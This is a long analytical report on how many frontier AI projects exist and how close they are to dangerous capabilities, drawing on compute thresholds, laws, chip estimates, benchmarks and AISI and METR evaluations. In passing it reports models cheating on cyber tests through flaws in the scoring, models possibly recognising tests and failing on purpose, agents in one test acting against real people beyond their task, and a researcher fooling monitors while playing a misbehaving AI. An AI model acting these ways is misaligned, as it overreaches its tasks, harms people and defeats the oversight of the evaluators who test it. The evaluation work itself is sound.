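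Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, extrapolates trends in investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year, and the number trained with close to the largest run's compute. It projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. The central figure is fairly close to Kumar and Manning's 24. By 2030, the median projection is over 200.

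The two forecasts disagree more about how many models will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run, and this moving threshold matters more for counting projects near the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number grows by 11% a year and reaches 11 in 2030. That implies about seven in 2026, half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Epoch AI's trend starts in 2010 and Kumar and Manning's data in 2017, which may explain part of the gap.

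Both forecasts cover the number of models that become public, not the number of projects. Fifteen models a year could come from fifteen developers, or from five that release three each. The number also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI, for example, treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

### The lines drawn in law

Legislators have also chosen training compute as their measure. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all use 10²⁶, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

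In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 52* explains. The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Such a list would be the closest thing to an official count, but none appears to be public as of December 2026.

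Epoch AI's list of twelve developers gives a rough idea of how many the European threshold covers. Some of the twelve may not be covered. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act doesn't apply to models offered only outside the EU, such as in China, and may not apply to image and video generators. Other developers have probably crossed the threshold since mid-2025, so the number could well be higher than twelve.

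On 29 August 2026 the Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned safety and security and went to companies the Commission hasn't named, while the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but it describes the 30 or so companies as answering questions about safety. If Mondaq's more detailed account is right, the figure of 30 counts makers of general-purpose models that hadn't published these summaries, and it is little evidence of how many are near dangerous capability.

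The American laws add a revenue test. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) shows that only large frontier developers have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Because the definition includes models still in training, it covers some that would not be on any public list.

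Illinois uses the same two figures and adds annual independent audits starting in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* expects the law to cover "only a handful" of developers today. Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315* names five that it could affect: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. New York's law has the same compute threshold, so it should cover mostly the same companies. As written, all three laws also apply to foreign developers whose models people in those states can use.

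Revenue alone would be a poor guide to which projects are near dangerous capability. Aramco earns far more than any AI start-up, and so do many banks and supermarkets. A list based on revenue would also miss government laboratories, which may sell nothing, and young companies funded by investors. A start-up could raise several billion dollars and train one of the most capable models in the world without having had any sales in the previous year. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but would not have to publish a safety framework. The revenue test is a reasonable way to spare small firms the cost of compliance, but it doesn't measure what a model can do.

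### Who has the hardware

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, so another way to make the list is to find out who has them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing hardware five leading developers were using in December 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

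Either Google DeepMind or OpenAI could have been first. Google DeepMind's 90% interval is wide, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's interval is 1.3 to 2.2 million.

The list of projects depends on whether one counts the hardware a company owns or the hardware it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave. A list of owners would leave out these two projects, which are among the most advanced, and include several companies that rent hardware to them. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the chips in one developer's data centre may be training a competitor's model.

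Hardware in use is a better measure, but it includes the chips that serve customers. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users, and a company with fewer customers could put a larger share into research. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

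The biggest gap is the absence of Chinese and European developers. Epoch AI chose these five companies, all American-owned, before making its estimates, so the absence isn't evidence that Chinese and European developers have too few chips.

### Benchmark rank and an evaluator's choice

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do more directly than compute or chip counts, though imperfectly. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, publishes a widely used index. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58 points. Earlier that month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had shared the lead at 53. Among open-weight models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked first at 46.3, followed by models from Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, according to Xiaomi's own figures, reported by SiliconANGLE. All three companies are Chinese.

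None of those three Chinese developers would be on the list of five produced by the moving compute line, and Xiaomi and Moonshot AI are missing even from Epoch AI's twelve. A ranking can therefore include projects that get good results from less compute, or whose compute nobody has estimated. It can also place a developer too high if that developer trains its models to do well on the benchmarks, and it leaves out unreleased models, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

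An evaluator with access to AI companies can examine their internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to work with AI companies, assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into an assessment of the industry. The first of these assessments covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR examined their most capable internal models, and the companies gave it unpublished information.

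METR's progress report gives no reason for choosing these four. The plan depended on partnership, so willingness to take part was probably one condition. The four include Meta but not xAI, which had the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, or any Chinese developer. An assessment like this can't include a project whose developer refuses access, however dangerous its models are. Evaluators can partly make up for this by testing models whose weights are public, as METR did in 2025 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

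### The rules applied to the industry

The table applies each rule to developers in the United States, China and Europe as of December 2026, using the latest evidence for each. It counts Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it. The exception is the first row, where the survey treats DeepMind as a separate project in London. Aramco, which passes the 10²⁵ line, is outside all three regions.

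| Rule | United States | China | Europe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared aim of building AGI | Almost half of 72 projects, including OpenAI | 5 projects | DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and others | Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020 |
| Has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's line) | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection | ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Huawei | Mistral | Epoch AI, mid-2025 |
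| Has a model within a factor of ten of the largest run | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | None | None | Epoch AI, mid-2025 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue (SB 53 and SB 315) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI potentially | None named | None named | Mondaq, 2026 |
| Among the largest users of hardware | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Not estimated | Not estimated | Epoch AI, December 2025 |
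| Leads a benchmark index | Anthropic, OpenAI | Xiaomi, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, among open-weight models | None among the leaders | Artificial Analysis and SiliconANGLE, September 2026 |
| Chosen for an industry assessment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | None | None | METR, spring 2026 |

The same five American companies appear in three of the rows, but the rows aren't independent. Two of them rely on Epoch AI's figures, and Epoch AI itself chose the five companies in the hardware row. The third is a law firm's informal guess at which companies the statute might cover. The agreement establishes that these five belong on any list, but it can't rule out others, and the benchmark row suggests there are some.

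### Whether two companies set the pace

Steve Newman argues for a much shorter list in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter of 2026. He accepts that hundreds of start-ups have raised $100 million or more, but says only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model now costs, and three of those have little to show for it. The other two are OpenAI and Anthropic, and he considers the race between them too close to call.

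Newman discounts each of the others for a different reason. Meta has constantly changed leadership and has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model. xAI built two gigantic data centres but couldn't make use of one of them, so it handed that one over to Anthropic. Google has done much better than either, but fewer than one in a hundred respondents to an informal survey preferred Gemini for coding, and Google DeepMind's own engineers prefer Claude. Newman still thinks it would be unwise to rule Google out, given its money, chips and staff.

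The September rankings support Newman's view, since Anthropic and OpenAI had the leading models. However, they came just before Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, so they are not a fair test of Google. 9to5Google reported the announcement on 30 September.

The hardware figures fit his claim less well. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 48% of the five companies' total. Economists often describe concentration by squaring each company's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the sum. Two companies with half the market each would give exactly 2. Epoch AI's median estimates give

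1 / (0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100²) ≈ 4.5

so the hardware is spread almost as evenly as it would be among four or five equal companies. Google DeepMind probably had more of it than Anthropic did.

These results are compatible, because the rankings show who is ahead and the hardware shows who has the computing power to catch up. Newman may well be right that two companies lead. But his evidence about Google comes mostly from programmers' choice of tools, and a model that programmers dislike could still be very good at biology. A company behind the leaders can also be near danger if its lag is short.

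For that reason, a list for testing should be longer than Newman's. Combining the table's compute and benchmark rows gives fourteen developers, including Aramco. DeepSeek and Alibaba should be added, since the case for leaving them out rests on a compute cutoff that Alibaba narrowly missed. That makes sixteen, not counting any projects hidden too well for these rules to find. The five American companies with the most compute should be tested first, because they have the means to reach a threshold soonest. Several of the other eleven, including Aramco and Inflection, will probably drop out at the first serious test.

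## Testing how close the leading projects are

Testers can only infer whether a model has a dangerous ability from whether it succeeds at a task. A failure may be due to poor testing, so tests are better at showing that a project has crossed a threshold than at showing that it hasn't.

Developers and outside evaluators mostly assess dangerous capabilities using question sets, trials with human volunteers, simulated network attacks, expert judgement, and long tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools and work through many steps unaided.

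### Question sets

The cheapest way to test a model is to give it an exam. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. It gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. They scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI says frontier models have since far surpassed these experts in biology and are fast catching up in chemistry.

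A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, provided it didn't see the answers in training. It doesn't show that a beginner could use that knowledge, so AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and work out why an experiment failed. A very low score would be some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a technique is unlikely to guide anyone through it, but leading models no longer score that low in biology. Question sets therefore can't distinguish a model that could help a beginner make a weapon from one that merely knows a lot of biology.

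### A laboratory trial with novices

To find out whether a model helps people in practice, researchers can give it to a randomly chosen group of volunteers and compare them with the rest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

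A study in the summer of 2025 had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone on five tasks for eight weeks. Together the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus not known to cause disease. One group of 76 had only the internet. The other 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group received a procedure to follow, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

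The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. Other results also showed signs of a modest benefit. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

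The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and with so few finishers even a large benefit could have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the share from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have detected this only 36% of the time. Suppose a reader began by thinking it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or did nothing. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and it would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time if there was nothing to find. After the null result, the reader's probability of a doubling should be

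0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

which is not much lower than the 50% they started with.

The result is even weaker evidence about newer models. The volunteers used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and they got GPT-5 only in August. In the DNA task, these models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A later model that gets them right could remove one of the main obstacles. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of the difficulty was in hand skills that people learn better by watching. A better model might not help much with those. We can't tell from the trial which obstacle would matter more for someone using a 2026 model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as an estimate of the worst case.

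A trial like this can show that a model gives real help, and a large one can put an upper limit on how much the tested models helped the participants. It can't show that the most capable current models lack the ability, because developers will have more capable models than those tested by the time the results appear. In this trial, the volunteers finished in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to be public.

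### Simulated network attacks

Cyber tests are faster because they don't need human volunteers. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Testers run each model several times and record how far it gets.

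Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish. The table shows this result and those AISI has published since, including four on two harder ranges.

| Model | Range | Runs finished | AISI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | April 2026 |
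| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

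With only ten runs each, a gap as wide as 3 against 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. GPT-5.5's count also changed from AISI's initial figure of 2 of 10, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But the later Mythos version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this shows that a model can become notably more capable without a new release.

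A finished run is strong evidence that a model has the ability under the conditions of the test, but a stalled run doesn't show whether the model has it. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the failure didn't show whether it could attack the industrial part. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stopped. AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it can't tell whether such a model lacks the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

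The Last Ones has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI built Zero Energy to be more realistic. It spent five months working on the range with the security company SpecterOps, added stronger protections, and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model was told only to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

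AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its completed runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The range was still easier to break into than a well-run company. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be out of reach at the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one of the Windows protections was off and that no security team was there to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre,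 the British agency that advises on defence against hacking, that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that he still thinks the newest models can probably break into some British organisations on their own.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, also tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Together with OpenAI's finding that Astra is at the company's Critical level, these results are good evidence that one project has a dangerous cyber capability.

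AISI's Zero Energy results are much weaker evidence about how many other projects have this capability, because AISI has published them only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models later. Until then, an analyst should record Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as untested on this range, not as having failed it.

### Long tasks for agents

A hacking test covers one threat, while loss of control and automated AI research depend on whether a model can carry out many kinds of long projects. To test this, METR used eight open-ended challenges and several benchmarks in spring 2026. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. In one of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing the original code.

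METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. The weakness in stealth bears directly on loss of control, because a model would need to avoid being noticed to escape its developers.

A finished project shows that the ability is present, but only if somebody inspects the work. In 2025, METR gave an agent a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automated check but very rarely passed manual review. Failure at one long task, like a stalled cyberattack, does not prove that an ability is absent. Repeated failures across varied tasks, with plenty of time and good tools, are better evidence, but someone has to decide when the testers have tried hard enough.

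### Expert judgement

In spring 2026, METR assessed four companies and judged that agents inside them could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. No single test could have produced this conclusion. Expert judgement can support a claim of absence like this because it combines test results with knowledge of how a company uses and monitors its models, but the claim is only as reliable as the experts and their information.

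Experts can be wrong in either direction. Before the novice trial, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. They overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. AISI made the opposite mistake when it expected Zero Energy to last through 2026.

Asking a developer's staff how much AI increases their output is easy but unreliable. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, and the median answer was four times as much. The company thinks the true figure is lower, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The employees may have believed their answers. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools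 had sped them up. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic survey, found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", and recommended a bigger sample and different wording.

Even well-informed experts may read the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

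### Why scores can be too low

A model works by producing tokens, which are short pieces of text, and testers usually limit how many it can use. The limit saves money and makes results comparable, but it may stop a model that would have succeeded with more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that frontier models had an 80% task horizon of roughly two hours on AISI's cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

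Testers can reduce this problem by raising the token budget in stages and plotting the score at each one. If the score is still rising when they stop, it's only a lower limit on the model's ability. If it has levelled off, a failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, so more tokens don't always help.

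An attacker can also try more than once. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts looks harmless if testers run it three times and it fails each time. If the attempts are independent, someone who runs it twenty times has about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Models sometimes fail tests for reasons unrelated to ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists refusals and faulty use of tools among the problems found in the records of 6,390 test runs. Since a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards off.

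A model may also recognise that it's in a test. AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to conceal who was running the test. AISI reports that the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the people involved. A model that recognises a test could hide its ability by failing on purpose, or look safer than it is by behaving better than it otherwise would.

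METR checked whether GPT-5 was failing deliberately by having another AI read its written reasoning and by sending OpenAI a list of questions. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Reading the reasoning works as a check only while models need to reason in writing. METR found in spring 2026 that the most advanced models still did so for hard tasks.

Saturation also hides ability. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks contains six that would take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. On a saturated test, a leading project appears to have stopped improving and its rivals appear to have caught up, even if neither has happened. Evaluators need harder tests, but models can saturate these faster than anyone can build them. Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt.

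### Why scores can be too high

Models sometimes cheat on tests by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program or finding the answer somewhere they weren't supposed to look. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model's task horizon can change considerably depending on how evaluators count the runs in which it cheated. Cheating doesn't show the ability the test was meant to measure, but it isn't reassuring either, because finding a flaw in the scoring program takes hacking skill.

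Testers' own mistakes can have the same effect. Because of the configuration error in Zero Energy, neither Astra model had to break in from outside. The institute describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The next version will have one starting position inside the network and one outside. Until AISI runs it, the result is stronger evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network than of whether they can get in.

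Making tests safer can also make them less accurate. During an AISI cyber evaluation in which agents had internet access, some agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around the start of October, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. The Zero Energy test ran without the internet access a real attacker would have, so in that respect it may have understated what the models can do.

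### Models that only the developer has

Even a perfect test measures only the model that the tester has. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in July and releases it in November, and outsiders publish their test results in December. By then the developer may have finished two more models. An analyst who assumes the tested model is the project's current best will overestimate the project's time to danger by about five months.

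The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic had trained but not released when METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic had finished training one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. Anyone testing only its public models would have missed all three. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from 1.7 times to 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

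Testing a model shortly before release helps only a little. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it in the middle of the month. The institute could therefore publish its results within weeks of the launch, but such a test doesn't cover the model's successors, which the developer may already be training or using.

Outsiders learn more if a company lets them examine its internal models and how it uses them. In METR's spring assessment, the four companies supplied details about the design of their models, their monitoring systems and harmful behaviour they had seen. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt. METR inferred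 that current models, which have to plan in writing, would find it very hard to evade monitoring. Testing only released models could not have shown this, because the result depends on the company's internal systems.

Access of this kind has limits. METR spent eleven weeks on its later study of Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted use of the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

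Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing a leading project's methods could bring more projects near the frontier. Withholding them also means that readers have to trust METR's judgement on some of the most important points, though they can see which points those are from a table METR published of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

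## Measuring how far behind the other projects are

OpenAI already has a model with a dangerous cyber capability. How soon other projects will have one depends on how far behind they are. Published estimates of the lag for the best open-weight and Chinese models range from about two to nine months. The estimates differ largely because people calculate the lag differently and use different tests.

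### Two ways to compute a lag

One way to measure how far behind a follower is is to look up when the frontier passed its score. For example, a hypothetical follower might score 155.6 on the ECI on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.3 Codex took the frontier to 155.9 on 5 February, so the follower would be 210 days behind, or about seven months.

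The other method is to divide the gap in scores by the frontier's usual speed. The gap is 11.4 points, and Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year:

11.4 / 14 ≈ 0.81 years, or about ten months

The answers differ because the frontier gained those 11.4 points in only seven months, a rate of almost 20 points a year. The date method measures the time since the leader had the follower's present score. The points method estimates how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present score if it improved by 14 points a year. If the follower instead improved at the leader's recent rate, it would need seven months, and the methods would agree.

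The date method leaves out the leader's latest jump. If Astra had scored 180, the follower would still be seven months behind by date, even though it would have more than twice as far to go. The points method includes the jump, but it requires guessing how fast the follower will improve, and it counts every point on the scale as the same amount of progress.

### The lags of individual projects

Most published estimates compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. They don't measure how far behind a company such as Google or Meta is, because its leading models are closed. But Epoch AI publishes scores and release dates for individual models, which can be used to calculate how far behind in time several projects were in early 2026.

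| Project | Model and release date | ECI | When the frontier reached that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 156.6 | 19 February 2026, with this model | None |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April | 155.1 | 5 February 2026 | 2 months |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6, 20 April | 151.6 | 18 November 2025 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, 20 April | 150.2 | 18 November 2025 | 5 months |
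| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.1, 7 April | 149.9 | 7 August 2025 | 8 months |

Google and Meta were much closer to the front than Newman's list of two companies suggests. Google's model had the highest score of any public model when it came out.

Zhipu AI appears to be three months further behind than Alibaba, but their scores differ by only 0.2 points. GPT-5 scored exactly 150 in August 2025, and no public model did clearly better until Gemini 3 Pro in November. A follower's lag is therefore measured from November if its model scores just above 150, and from August if it scores just below. Each score's uncertainty interval is about ten points wide, so the difference between the two companies is noise. A lag computed from a single model's score can easily be wrong by a few months.

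### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI reduces this noise by averaging over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. It tested this by recalculating the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

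By this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average. The rule favors them, because a model that probably falls slightly short still counts as caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives about seven months, so the two methods disagree on real data as well.

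In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months. That estimate covered almost three years, while the newer one covers five months, so the increase from three to four months is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

The most recent estimate, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. At release, its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind.

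By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A project's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each model is two months behind when it comes out. The follower's lag rises from two months to six before each new release and averages four. The same project can therefore be described as two months behind at release or four months behind on average.

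Raschka also puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, at 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Amazon was not among the sixteen developers identified under the earlier rules, and it should be added for testing.

Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The best evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

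CAISI used a method similar to the ECI but gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Much of its disagreement with DeepSeek comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

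Eight months is a more credible estimate of how far behind DeepSeek is than two. CAISI is part of a government that regards China as a rival, so people might suspect it of choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly. But it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and its cyber result for a later Chinese model agreed with that of the British institute AISI.

The lag could also grow. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that Chinese models might fall nine months behind because of tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models. On one of Artificial Analysis' indexes, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47. Both these figures and Raschka's lag of 64 days for the same Kimi model could be right, because he used a different index and measured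 time instead of points, and the nine months is a forecast.

The difference matters for Amodei's plan, in which the lead over China limits how long companies in democratic countries can slow down. A six-month pause would outlast a two-month lead but use up only two-thirds of a nine-month one. There is no agreed figure for how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

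### Why one model has several lags

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models. Their estimates of how far it lagged ranged from two to seven months.

| What was compared | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI's own claim | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
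| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The second row is from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). The developer's claim and both CAISI results are from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the other two rows are from AISI.

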